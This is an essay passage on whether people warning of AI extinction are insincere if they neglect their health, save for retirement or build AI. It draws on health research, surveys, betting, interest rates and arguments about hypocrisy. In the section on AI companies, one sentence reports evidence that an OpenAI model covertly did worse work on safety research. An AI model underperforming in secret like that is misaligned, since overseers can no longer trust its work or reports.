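Under his formula, pessimism about AI also reduces the benefit of a better diet. If ordinary causes kill 2% of people a year, life expectancy is 50 years, and a diet that cuts the rate to 1.8% adds 5.6 years. With a further 1% yearly risk of death from AI, the diet adds 2.4 years, and with a 10% yearly risk it adds about seven weeks. Real death rates rise with age, so these figures are not forecasts for anyone, but they show that the gain shrinks quickly as the risk from AI grows, though it never reaches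 zero.

The behavioural scientist Daniel Nettle found much the same in *Why Are There Social Gradients in Preventative Health Behavior?* (2010), which models why poorer people, who face more dangers they cannot control, put less effort into their health. In the model, effort spent on health leaves less for other valuable things. Nettle tried rates of unavoidable death of 1%, 2% and 3% a year. The best amount of effort fell as the rate rose, but it was still well above zero at 3%. A 3% yearly risk comes to about 26% over a decade, considerably more than Hubinger's 10%.

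### People who have learned that they will die early

It is hard to test whether people behave like this, because those with short life expectancies also tend to be poorer and to have had worse schooling. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and incurable brain disease that usually appears in middle age and kills over the following decades. Each child of a parent with the disease has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation that causes it.

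Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, compared people who had started with the same odds of inheriting the mutation for Huntington's disease. Those who turned out to have it completed less education and less job training. The elasticity of college attendance with respect to life expectancy was about 1.0, so a 10% shorter life expectancy went with roughly 10% less college attendance. However, the disease can affect thinking before it is diagnosed, so some of the difference could be a symptom rather than a decision.

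College and a healthy diet both take effort now and bring benefits later. If the same elasticity applied to health, which is a big assumption, we could work out how much less effort to expect from a worried person. The losses worked out earlier for a 23-year-old are about 4% of the 57 years he has left at a 5% risk over 30 years, and about 9% at Hubinger's estimate. A man who exercised 4% or 9% less would hardly notice the change, and a critic would not see it in a photograph of him.

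*Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) reports that few people at risk of the disease take the genetic test before they have symptoms, although it costs little and predicts the disease perfectly. Those who stay untested express optimistic beliefs about their health and, unlike people with a confirmed diagnosis, make decisions such as when to retire as if they did not have the disease. By the rule, someone with even odds of an early death should partly adjust their plans, but these people seem not to adjust at all. Mowshowitz says that many people who worry about AI similarly shut the information off from the rest of their minds and live as if the risk did not exist. He considers this a mistake, but a less harmful one than overreacting.

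Research on health habits also suggests that a sense of doom affects some behaviour. In three experiments, Gillian Pepper and Nettle gave participants manipulated projections of their life expectancy, telling some that the number resulted from behaviour they could control and others that it did not. Brown and Pepper report that this influenced whether participants chose a healthy or an unhealthy food as a reward, which fits the idea that people take less care when they think their death is out of their control. In surveys, people who see more uncontrollable risk report less effort to stay healthy, though surveys alone cannot establish which causes which. Brown and Pepper note that taking less care can be reasonable when the belief in uncontrollable risk is accurate, and that it may then be unethical to talk people out of it.

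Weight may depend less on how long people expect to live than some habits do. *Who gets a mammogram amongst European women aged 50-69 years?* summarises results from Fang and colleagues, who found that people who expected to live longer were less likely to smoke, but found no such effect on obesity or heavy drinking.

### Staying alive for better medicine

Nesov suggested that survivors of AGI might live for as long as they like. If so, people who expect AGI have a reason to take more care of their health, because someone who dies of a heart attack the year before the necessary medicine arrives would miss those extra years.

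The extra benefit of a healthy diet depends mainly on how likely someone is to die before life-extending medicine arrives. Suppose it arrives in 20 years, with a 50% chance that things go well and survivors gain 50 years. A man of 60 has perhaps a 65% chance of living another 20 years, and a diet that cut his risk of death by about a tenth would raise this to about 68%. The extra three percentage points add 0.03 × 0.5 × 50 years, or nine months, to the diet's ordinary benefits. A man of 23 is very likely to live another 20 years whatever he eats. If the diet raised his chances by 0.2 percentage points, he would gain less than three weeks by the same calculation.

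Replacing 50 years with 1,000 makes both figures 20 times larger, and some people who make the argument have lifespans roughly that long in mind.

The argument also partly supports neglect. If doctors in 2046 can repair arteries, the damage a young man does to his now will matter less, because he will be cured before it kills him. The prospect of better medicine makes it more important for him to survive until it arrives, and less important to prevent diseases that would have killed him afterwards. An older smoker who expects such medicine therefore has an excellent reason to stop, while a 23-year-old who eats mostly pizza has a rather weak reason to eat better and would benefit more from wearing a seat belt.

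### Advice from people who expect the worst

Mowshowitz thinks AI would very likely wipe out everything of value if someone built AGI reasonably soon. But he tells even people who put the chance of doom very high that "Normal Life is Worth Living". A normal future might still happen, and people who have not prepared for one will worry about it, strain their relationships and find it harder to admit they were wrong. He gives similar advice about having children and, with a few adjustments, about saving.

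The main argument for this is that people gain little by giving up on the future. Borrowing money, eating whatever one likes and skipping exercise bring less pleasure as they go on, while the damage to health and finances builds up. Mowshowitz thinks living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a day or a month, perhaps a year, and then feels empty. Even the most extreme forecasts he has seen leave enough time for the damage to be felt. He does accept some changes, such as doing the things one most wants to do sooner. His estimate of how long the fun lasts is an impression, and he acknowledges that people differ. But his point about timing is better supported, since someone who stops exercising today will probably feel worse well before any catastrophe arrives.

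He also has a reason that concerns other people, which is that someone who wants to reduce the risk should stay sane, healthy and solvent in case a chance to help comes later. Good health then protects their ability to help, as well as adding years at the end of life.

People had told Anna Salamon, who helped found an organisation that teaches reasoning skills, that they were putting parts of normal life on hold because AI was an emergency. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Salamon (2022) replies that whether this makes sense depends on how long the emergency lasts and how well people know what to do about it. Skipping sleep, meals or exercise gives people more time now but leaves them less able to work later. That can be reasonable for someone with five hours to finish a task, but someone who wants to get the most done over a year should still get enough sleep.

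Knowledge matters because a narrow sacrifice helps only if it is the right one. A homeowner who knows that she will lose her house unless she pays the mortgage may sensibly take extra shifts at a mind-numbing job. Salamon thinks nobody has an accurate picture of what would help with AI, so general abilities such as health, friendships and wide knowledge are more likely to be useful than whatever people give them up for. She would not have been surprised if the most dangerous period were two years away or more than thirty. But her advice depends more on the uncertainty about what would help than on the timing, and she thinks it mostly holds even if AI arrives within five years. She sees people saying they don't have time to exercise as a warning sign of burnout.

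Salamon's evidence comes from people she knows and from her own life. When a reader asked how many people had lost the ability to enjoy serious hobbies through this kind of work, she could easily name five who had told her so unprompted, and guessed at about twenty more. Around 2016 she wanted a child but decided to wait because of AI, after consulting everyone near her who seemed to understand the psychology. She was later in "a sort of bleached out depression", which she attributed partly to that decision. These cases show that such sacrifices can go wrong, but they give little idea of how often.

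Rob Bensinger, another member of the forum, liked her post but worried that such advice treats AI and daily life as separate. He pointed out that parents who save for their children's education also have reason to reduce the chance that AI kills the children before they are old enough to use the money. He thought many readers needed almost the opposite advice, because they were asking too little of themselves and could do harder things without breaking down. Salamon agreed that AI and daily life aren't separate, but doubted that people can postpone their deepest wishes simply because there is an argument for doing so. They disagreed largely about whether people more often ask too much or too little of themselves, and neither had data on that.

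Posts on the Effective Altruism Forum make a blunter case against giving up exercise. One comparison is to a driver who crosses America at top speed, ignores every warning light, and breaks down on the way. Another argument is that fit people make more persuasive campaigners. The friends on LessWrong are slight evidence of this, whether or not their reasoning is sound.

### Too busy to be healthy

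The LessWrong newcomer's joke about work too important to leave time for health is, if taken seriously, the best excuse an altruist has, and the numbers give it some support. The World Health Organization recommends at least 150 minutes of moderate exercise a week, which is about 4% of a 60-hour working week. If a year of someone's work cuts the risk of extinction by one in a billion, it saves eight lives in expectation. Losing 4% of that work would mean a third of a life lost each year, which is a lot to give up for one person's fitness.

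But the excuse works only if exercise would take time away from useful work. Few people work every waking hour, and those who skip the gym may spend the time watching television. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about children, observing that people can do only so much creative work in a day. Even when exercise replaces work, total output doesn't fall if the remaining hours become a little over 4% more productive. Exercise may also lengthen a career. Two extra years would add 5% to a 40-year career, although someone who expects the decisive period within five years can't count on them.

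The excuse also holds only if the work is as valuable as the worker believes. Salamon has seen people exhaust themselves on fairly arbitrary machine-learning internships because they thought AI risk required it, and she doubts that this made sense. An engineer with a week to fix a dangerous fault in a system has a much better reason to skip exercise, since she knows what to do and can start exercising again the week after.

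A poor diet is harder to excuse by lack of time, because eating better need not take much time. Cooking takes longer than ordering a pizza, but a busy person can buy nuts, fruit and wholemeal bread as quickly as crisps and white bread. The change mostly requires him to give up some pleasure and use willpower. If his work uses up his willpower, he may have a reasonable excuse, but it is a different excuse from having no time.

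## Does neglecting one's health show that one does not believe in the AI risk?

A critic who infers from someone's weight that their fear of AI is fake assumes that people who worry about AI neglect their health, and that sincere worriers neglect it less than people who are only pretending. Hardly anyone has checked the first assumption, and there is good reason to doubt that sincerity makes much difference to how much people neglect their health.

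### Are worried people less healthy than others?

The most promising data come from Scott Alexander's surveys of the readers of his blogs, Slate Star Codex and its successor Astral Codex Ten (ACX), many of whom worry about AI. About 5,500 readers answered the survey reported in his *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017), which included questions about whether they lifted weights and how much superintelligent AI concerned them. Lifting weights correlated weakly with being satisfied with life, being right-wing and not being a night owl, at about 0.1 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Alexander listed only the correlations above roughly 0.1 that he found interesting, and concern about AI was not among them. A strong link would probably have appeared, but a weak one could easily have been left out.

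Alexander asked better questions five years later. The *2022 ACX Survey Results* cover 7,341 readers. He asked them for their body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres), their diet, their retirement savings and the percentage chance that AI will destroy humanity before 2100. In a sample of that size, even a correlation of 0.03 would be statistically significant. But nobody appears to have published a comparison of the other answers with the AI estimates. Alexander's *ACX Survey Results 2025* discusses long Covid, crime and architecture, and invites readers to download the data and investigate other questions.

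Comparing these readers' weight with the general public's would be misleading because the two groups differ in age and education, and weight varies with both. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, a LessWrong post, compares the 2025 ACX readers with a large survey of Americans. The readers were about twelve years younger on average, 88% were men, against 45% of the Americans, and 51% had a graduate or professional degree, against 14%. Gallup found that 30% of Americans aged 18 to 34 call themselves overweight, compared with 44% of those aged 35 to 54. In an older Gallup analysis, the average BMI was 26.3 for people with postgraduate education and 27.6 for people with no more than a high school education. ACX readers could therefore be slimmer than the average American and still heavier than other educated people of their age. They also differ in how much they worry about existential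 risk from AI, with about 43% somewhat or extremely worried and 35% not very worried or not worried at all.

Other surveys have the same problem. The *2014 Survey Results* for LessWrong, with 1,503 respondents, show that 2% were vegan, 8% were vegetarian and 14% sometimes followed a "paleo" diet. The numerical results include the respondents' average height and average weekly hours online (43), but not their weight.

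Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and often choose AI risk as their cause, are much more likely than the public to avoid meat. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* (2018), 39% were vegetarian or vegan, about ten times the American rate, and by 2024 the share was about 46%. These figures are only weak evidence that people who worry about AI take care of their health, because many effective altruists give up meat for the animals' sake, and a vegan diet can still be unhealthy. The survey also includes people whose main concern is malaria or factory farming.

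Personal impressions of effective altruists' and rationalists' weight and fitness conflict. An attendee at an effective altruism conference in London estimated that only two of the roughly hundred people they had met were overweight, and wondered whether the movement was putting heavier people off. Others replied that the attendees' age and education could explain it, and one had seen many more overweight members around San Francisco. A LessWrong member in Texas claimed never to have met a fit rationalist, but then remembered some healthy ones at a meeting in India. Other members replied with examples of rationalists who were climbers or college basketball players.

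So the data don't settle whether people who worry about AI are less healthy than comparable people who don't. The critic may still be right about a particular person.

### Meaning to do something and doing it

People often fail to do what they sincerely intend to do. Psychologists have studied this intention–behaviour gap for decades, and Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, estimate that people act on their intentions about half the time. Someone who eats badly may therefore still mind dying and believe what they say about danger.

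One of two common ways to measure the gap between intention and behaviour is to calculate how much of the variation in people's behaviour their intentions account for (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond the cross‐section*). In the meta-analyses that Jekauc and colleagues cite, intentions account for 23% to 28% of the variation in physical activity. Conner and Norman's *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* gives 18% to 23% for a wide range of behaviours. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, combined 92 studies of exercise with 47,548 participants and found a correlation of 0.41. Squaring that gives about 17%, which leaves more than four fifths of the variation in exercise unexplained by intention.

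Other researchers calculate what percentage of people who intend to act don't do so. Rhodes and de Bruijn did this for physical activity and got 46%. *From Intention to Enactment*, a June 2026 study of 1,670 students, got 35%. Its full results are more useful here than the percentage, because a critic has to infer what someone intended from what they did.

| | Active | Inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to exercise regularly | 43.2% | 23.8% |
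| Did not intend to | 8.3% | 24.7% |

Of the students, 67% intended to exercise. Among those who were inactive, 49% had intended to (23.8 out of every 48.5). An observer who concluded from a student's inactivity that the student had no intention of exercising would therefore be wrong about half the time. Inactivity is some evidence, since it lowers the probability of an intention to exercise from 67% to 49%, but it is poor evidence even about an intention to do the thing being observed.

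These are correlations, and habits can shape intentions as well as result from them. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, avoided that problem by collecting 47 experiments in which researchers randomly assigned people to treatments that strengthened their intentions. On average, the treatments raised intentions by about two thirds of a standard deviation but changed behaviour by only about one third.

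Jekauc and colleagues think that the usual methods mismeasure the gap between intentions and behaviour. Researchers may ask whether someone intends to exercise regularly over the next six months, then count the minutes of exercise in a single week. This mismatch makes intentions look less powerful than they are. Intentions also change from day to day. In one study, 71% of the variation in daily intentions to be active was within the same person rather than between people. Some apparent failures of will are therefore changes of mind. This helps the critic a little, but a critic who has only a photograph knows even less about the person's intentions than a researcher who used a badly timed questionnaire.

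Many more steps also separate a belief about AI from eating well than separate an intention to jog from jogging. The worried person must want a long life, think that diet will make a real difference to it, decide that the difference is worth the trouble, form an intention and then carry it out. Someone can fail at any of these steps while remaining entirely convinced that AI is dangerous, and if they think the danger is high enough, it may even be reasonable for them to put less effort into their health.

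### Doctors who smoke

Doctors are a good test of whether people act on the risks they believe in, because nobody seriously doubts that they believe cigarettes kill. *Smoking Prevalence among Physicians*, a meta-analysis of 246 studies and 497,081 physicians, found that 21% smoked. The rate was 24% among family practitioners, who presumably advise patients to quit more often than most doctors do, and 8% among paediatricians.

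Weight follows a similar pattern. *Obesity prevalence among healthcare professionals in England* (Kyle et al., 2017) found that about 25% of nurses were obese, compared with 24% of people working outside health care and 14% of a group of other health professionals that included doctors. No one has seen what superintelligence would do to people, but nurses do see what heart disease and diabetes do, and that doesn't seem to have made them thinner than people outside health care.

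Knowledge may have had more effect on smoking. Smith and Leggat (2007), in *An international review of tobacco smoking in the medical profession*, examined 81 studies and found that doctors' smoking had declined steadily in most developed countries, though it remained high in some. But smoking was also falling among other people, as prices rose and rules became stricter, so doctors' knowledge can't explain the whole decline. These cases suggest that it is easy to misjudge people's beliefs from their behaviour, though not that belief never affects behaviour. Anyone who took smoking as proof of disbelief in its harms would misjudge about a fifth of the doctors in these studies.

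### How much a bad diet should count

A likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Nobody has measured the real numbers here, so suppose for illustration that 60% of people who sincerely fear AI neglect their diet, and that 70% of people who only pretend to fear it neglect theirs. Suppose also that a listener is 80% confident that a speaker is sincere, and then learns that the speaker neglects his diet.

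Out of 100 such speakers, 80 are sincere, and 48 of those neglect their diet. The other 20 are insincere, and 14 of those neglect it. Of the 62 who neglect their diet, 48 are sincere, so the listener's confidence that a speaker who neglects their diet is sincere should fall from 80% to about 77%.

The likelihood ratio is 60/70, or 0.86. A critic would need about nine independent pieces of evidence of this strength to bring the listener down to even odds. Diet, weight and exercise don't count as three independent pieces, because they tend to go together. A single fact could have the same effect as the nine if it were four times as common among the insincere as among the sincere.

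A critic could dispute these numbers, and different ones would change the result. If only 30% of sincere people neglected their diet, the listener's confidence would fall to 63%. But the evidence from doctors and exercise makes it hard to believe that sincerity has so large an effect, and fatalism may have the opposite effect. If expecting a catastrophe leads people to take slightly worse care of themselves, the ratio rises above 1 and the pizza becomes weak evidence that the speaker is sincere.

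Conduct is better evidence of a belief when it follows closely from the belief and would require a sacrifice from anyone who was pretending. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 project, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. By his account, he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth, though OpenAI later said that it would not take them. Suppose that one in ten sincere people and one in a hundred insincere people would do this. The same listener's confidence in the person's sincerity would then rise from 80% to 98%.

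### Saving for retirement

Critics often ask people who worry about AI extinction about their pensions, since retirement savings are useless if humanity dies out first. The psychologist Paul Bloom has described meeting a computer science professor who put the chance of extinction within about ten years at 99%. Bloom asked whether the professor was saving for retirement or for his children's education, and he avoided the question. Bloom suspected that the professor's views had no effect on how he lived.

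Matteo Wong reported in *The Atlantic* (*The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, 2025) that Soares puts no money into his 401(k), the usual American workplace pension, because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Wong also spoke to Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 2023 extinction statement. Hendrycks expects everything to be automated by the time he could draw a pension, "if we're around".

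Soares expects that nobody will be alive to spend retirement savings, while Hendrycks allows for a future in which people are alive but don't need pensions. An optimist who expects machines to make everyone rich could decide not to save for the same reason as Hendrycks. Not saving is therefore better evidence that someone expects AI to transform the world than that they expect it to kill everyone. It also requires little sacrifice, at least for now, because they can spend the money instead.

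Saving for old age, on the other hand, is poor evidence of insincerity unless the person claims to be nearly certain of doom. Suppose a woman has £200 a month to divide between the present and her old age. She cares equally about both, and an extra pound is worth half as much to her when she has twice as many. If she is sure to reach old age, she should save £100. She should save about £95 if there is a 10% chance that a catastrophe comes first, £67 if the chance is 50%, and about £10 if it is 95%. Someone who shared Hubinger's 10% and thought the danger would pass within the decade should therefore save nearly as much as someone who expects no catastrophe. Only people near Soares's end of the range, or Bloom's professor, have much to explain if they save normally.

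Even people who plan for the future as though there were no AI risk might have a reason other than disbelief. People at risk of Huntington's disease often plan their retirement as though they did not have it, though they can hardly doubt that the disease exists.

There is some evidence that fear of catastrophe affects a country's saving. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, Joel Slemrod (1986) found that Americans saved a smaller share of their incomes when nuclear war seemed closer. He measured the threat by the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets to show how close it thinks the world is to disaster. But the editors moved the clock only eleven times between 1947 and 1984, and many other influences on saving changed over those years. Even if Slemrod is right that frightened people save less on average, we can't tell from one person's saving whether that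 person is frightened.

### Bets on the end of the world

Economists like to ask people to bet on their beliefs, because anyone can claim a belief without risking anything. An ordinary bet on extinction is useless to the pessimist, who could never collect. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan made a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares. So that Yudkowsky could benefit even if he was right, Caplan paid him $100 immediately. If AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation.

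The bet is in effect a loan that Yudkowsky need not repay if everyone is dead. Repaying double after 13 years amounts to interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation. If he could have borrowed the $100 elsewhere at 2% above inflation, he would have owed $129, and the bet would be a good deal for him only if he thought the chance of doom by 2030 was above about 35%. If he would otherwise have borrowed on a credit card, the bet would be a good deal whatever he thought the chance was. With only $100 involved, he might also have accepted a bad deal to make a point. The bet is therefore weak evidence of how strongly he believes in the risk.

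Larger bets would reveal more, but most sincere worriers should refuse them. A borrower who expects a 10% chance of extinction over ten years can justify paying about one extra percentage point of interest a year on a loan, since that is roughly the yearly chance of never having to repay it. A private lender will usually want much more than one point to cover the risk of ordinary default, so no deal suits both sides, even when their estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of a hundred.

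The pessimist also has to enjoy the money before the end, because he gains nothing from being right if he invests it. And he can be right about the catastrophe but wrong about the year. If he borrows until 2030 and everyone dies in 2032, he will spend his last two years paying off the bet.

Tyler Cowen, another economist, has told people who fear AI to bet against the stock market, or to buy investments that gain when prices swing. This works only if markets fall while there is still time to spend the winnings. In the AI 2027 scenario, someone who bet against AI companies would probably go bankrupt during the boom before the catastrophe. Cowen's advice makes more sense for people who expect a visible series of smaller disasters first, and it is fair to ask them what they have done about that forecast.

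### Interest rates

In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that interest rates should be high if investors as a whole expect advanced AI soon, whether they think it will go well or badly. (EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.) People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to die soon. When fewer people save and more want to borrow, interest rates rise.

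A standard formula in economics captures both effects:

r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, after inflation, and ρ is how impatient people are. The yearly chance of extinction is δ, g is the rate at which people expect their consumption to grow, and γ is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, g is 1.5%, γ is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, r is 2.5%. A 10% chance of extinction over a decade raises it to about 3.5%. If people instead expected AI to make consumption grow by 30% a year, r would be above 30%.

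Long-term real rates were nowhere near that when Chow and colleagues wrote. They concluded that markets were not expecting transformative AI, good or bad, in the next 30 years, and that anyone confident it would arrive by then had a chance to make money by borrowing at long-term rates or betting against long-term bonds.

The argument is strongest against forecasts of explosive growth, which would have an enormous effect on interest rates. An expectation of extinction would be harder to detect in the data. The real yield on ten-year American government bonds rose by about three percentage points between late 2021 and late 2023, mainly because the central bank was fighting inflation. A one-point increase due to fear of AI would be easy to miss among changes of that size.

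Interest rates also can't show whether a particular worrier is sincere. The few thousand people who work on AI risk own such a small share of the world's bonds that rates would not move if they all emptied their savings. Low rates are evidence about what most investors believed, and in early 2023 most had probably given the end of the world very little thought.

For the worriers themselves, this chance to make money has the same flaw as Cowen's. A person who bets against bonds profits when other investors come to share the fear and push rates up. If the catastrophe takes those investors by surprise, the bet pays nothing. A sincere believer who thinks the public will stay calm until it is too late therefore has no reason to make the bet.

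### Companies that build what they warn about

The charge of insincerity is much stronger against companies than against individuals. Several of the leaders who signed the 2023 extinction statement were building the technology it described. Lazar and colleagues wrote that such leaders should shut down their data centres if they thought the danger was near. They were also suspicious of the signatories' motives, because they thought the signatories' proposed rules for future rogue AI would entrench the power of the leading companies. They compared these leaders to a Prometheus who wants both to profit from bringing people fire and to be trusted as the firefighter.

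The excuses for a bad diet don't apply to a company that builds AI while its leaders warn of extinction. Eating pizza does nothing to bring about the disaster a person fears, but training ever more capable models may. A lapse of willpower can explain the pizza, but not several years of raising money, renting computers and hiring staff with a board's approval. If the leaders don't believe their warning, the chance to become extremely rich is an obvious reason to build the technology anyway. A listener should therefore take building dangerous AI as much stronger evidence of insincerity than any health habit.

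The companies answer that someone else would build powerful AI anyway. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet", arguing that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the frontier. OpenAI gave a different reason in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023): releasing gradually more powerful systems gives society time to adapt, which a sudden leap would not.

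Anthropic's argument is at least consistent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its leaders think the chance of catastrophe is 20% if they leave the race to others and 18% if they take part. They can then believe in the danger and still have good reason to build AI, because taking part lowers the risk by two percentage points, or 160 million lives in expectation. But if another well-funded competitor makes everyone hurry, the second figure might be 22%, and taking part would add to the danger. Nobody can measure either figure, and people whose fortunes depend on the answer are poorly placed to estimate it.

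Outsiders can still check whether a company meets the duty Soares attaches to this excuse, by looking at whether it gives up money for safety and tries to slow the race.

Anthropic did some of this in 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the American government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

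These steps are better evidence than a signature on a statement, but the delay is small. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Smaller-scale research continues. A company that wanted only to appear responsible could accept a six-week pause, particularly if it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The halt to general releases probably costs more, since customers pay for new models and rivals will go on offering theirs. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic had made an operating loss in the third quarter and had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Those commitments make a pause more expensive, and therefore stronger evidence, but they also make it hard to believe that a pause could last long.

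OpenAI's record for the year is harder to interpret. In October it dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the three accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been told that the problem was how he communicated with an outside evaluator of AI risks. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to safety concerns. If the researchers are right, the company behaved much as critics would predict. Yet a month later it published evidence that one of its models had covertly done worse work on safety research, which a company interested only in its image would have had good reason to withhold.

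An employee of a leading AI company has offered another argument against the idea that the warnings are a sales technique. Executives, the employee points out, tend to talk about extinction less as their companies grow and commercial pressure increases, while junior staff, whose remarks get less scrutiny, talk about it more. If the warnings were advertising, we would expect the opposite. Meta, which has as much reason to advertise as anyone, hardly mentions the risk. The employee is not neutral, but anyone can check these claims about public behaviour against the record. The difference between executives and junior staff also suggests that a company should not be treated as a single speaker, since Coxon and Hubinger could be sincere even if their employer's executives were not.

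The leaders may believe the warning and also believe, a little too easily, that the safest course is the one that makes them rich. This is more likely than simple honesty or lying, the two possibilities that critics and defenders tend to consider. If it is true, more evidence about the leaders' sincerity wouldn't help, because it would show that they are sincere. The two sides would have to argue about whether the leaders' presence in the race really lowers the risk.

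## Why does an accusation of hypocrisy persuade, and does it bear on whether the risk is real?

Suppose a critic proved that everyone who warns about AI extinction is insincere. People would have good reason to stop taking their word for it, but AI would be exactly as dangerous as before. As an argument that the risk is unreal, the personal version of the charge goes like this:

1. This person says that AI could kill everyone.
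2. This person neglects their own diet and health.
3. Therefore, AI is not going to kill everyone.

Someone can worry about AI extinction and neglect their own health, and the risk can still be real. Whether a superintelligence would turn against people depends on how companies train it, what it can do and who could stop it, and nobody's eating habits affect any of that. Similarly, if an astronomer calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth, her smoking doesn't change its path.

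Few critics would state the argument this way, and many would say they meant something else. Philosophers who study bad arguments think some of the other possible meanings are reasonable.

### Tu quoque

Logic textbooks call it tu quoque, Latin for "you too", when someone answers a claim by pointing out that the speaker does not live by it. It is a kind of ad hominem argument, which uses a fact about a person to discredit that person's view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes three versions. In the abusive version, someone rejects a plan for the wetlands because its author once hunted without a licence. In the circumstantial version, someone rejects factory owners' studies of their own pollution because the owners gain from the result. In the tu quoque version, someone rejects a neighbour's advice to exercise because she doesn't exercise herself, though the advice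 may still be good.

By these definitions, the friends on LessWrong came closer to the abusive version than to a tu quoque, because the man in the photograph had not told them to lose weight. Seymour's claim that warnings about AI are a sales pitch is the circumstantial version. In a true tu quoque, the speaker breaks his own advice, as when an executive calls for a slower AI race while speeding up his own company's work.

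Some philosophers no longer treat every such argument as a mistake. In *Formalization of the Ad Hominem Argumentation Scheme*, Douglas Walton treats the circumstantial version as defeasible, meaning that it can carry some weight until someone answers its critical questions well. Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, discuss attacks claiming that a person's situation makes it inappropriate for them to take a certain view or make a certain criticism. Such a complaint can be fair even when the criticism is true.

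In *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy* (2008), the philosopher Scott Aikin imagines a father who smokes and tells his son not to. The son answers that his father has no right to lecture him. The son is challenging his father's authority, on the grounds that a man who ignores his own advice may not believe it, but he hasn't claimed that smoking is safe.

Aikin thinks this challenge works only under certain conditions. The two people's circumstances must be similar. A father who stays up after sending his child to bed isn't a hypocrite, because adults need less sleep. The lapse must be a habit, since a vegetarian who eats ribs once may be weak-willed but sincere. It must also be recent. An atheist who was an altar boy 30 years ago has simply changed his mind. A bad diet is usually habitual and recent, but the worrier's advice was about AI, so eating badly doesn't go against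 it.

Aikin allows that a failing in a related area can also count against someone's judgement. If the father doesn't smoke but drinks too much and chases women, the son may doubt his judgement about how to live, and therefore about smoking. This is Aikin's closest case to the charge about diet, and its force depends on how related the two subjects are. William Bennett, an American writer on virtue, gambled, but Aikin thinks it a stretch to dismiss what he said about honesty and loyalty for that reason.

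Even if diet and AI are both dangers to life, a worrier's poor diet is weak evidence that he misjudges the risk from AI. He probably knows that vegetables are good for him but lacks the willpower or interest to eat them, and neither has much to do with forecasting what a machine will do. The critic has a better case against someone who teaches people to reason well and get what they want, as the man in the photograph did, because running his own life is closer to what he claims to be good at.

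### Taking someone's word for it

A lawyer may attack a witness's credibility because the jurors did not see the crime and have to rely on the witness. *Ad Hominem Arguments as Legitimate Rebuttals* gives this as a widely accepted exception to the rule against personal attacks. It also discusses the philosopher Salmon's stricter view that such an attack is fallacious unless most of what the person says on the subject is false. Salmon thinks this condition is "hardly ever true". A poor diet doesn't show that most of what someone says about AI is false.

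Evidence about Coxon's and Hubinger's honesty matters because warnings about AI are partly testimony and partly argument. A patient reader can assess the reasoning about training and unintended aims without trusting anyone, but has to take Coxon's word for what staff at two AI companies fear. A reader who adopts Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is mostly relying on Hubinger's judgement.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader would put the risk at 10% if she were sure a speaker was sincere, and at 5% if she had never heard of him. If she is 80% confident that he is sincere, her estimate is 9%. With the illustrative figures used earlier, learning that he neglects his diet would reduce her confidence to about 77%, and her estimate to about 8.9%. If she discovered that he was a complete fraud, her estimate would fall to 5% but no lower, because a fraud's warning isn't evidence for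 or against the risk.

Aikin points out that evidence against a speaker can also weaken an argument the speaker sets out in full. An insincere or incompetent expert may have picked convenient evidence or ignored standard objections, and most readers would not notice. The worry is fair, but a reader can address it by consulting another expert. Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 AI researchers, and leaving out any one of them for hypocrisy would hardly change the results.

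### Advice that nobody can follow

People's conduct can also show that their advice is impractical. Aikin quotes the conservative critic Peter Schweizer, who asks how liberal prescriptions can work for everyone else if they don't work for the liberals who recommend them. If someone believes in a plan and has the means to follow it but still doesn't, the plan may be too hard for people to follow. This objection applies only to advice, since nobody has to carry out a forecast.

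Many people who warn about AI also give advice, usually to slow down or stop. When company leaders give this advice and then train a bigger model, they resemble Al Gore, whose critics called him a hypocrite for flying around to warn about carbon emissions. Aikin defends Gore by comparing him to a passenger during a train robbery. The passengers could overpower the robber if they all rushed him, but anyone who tried it alone would be shot. A passenger who says everyone should rush the robber, but stays in his seat until the others agree, is not a hypocrite.

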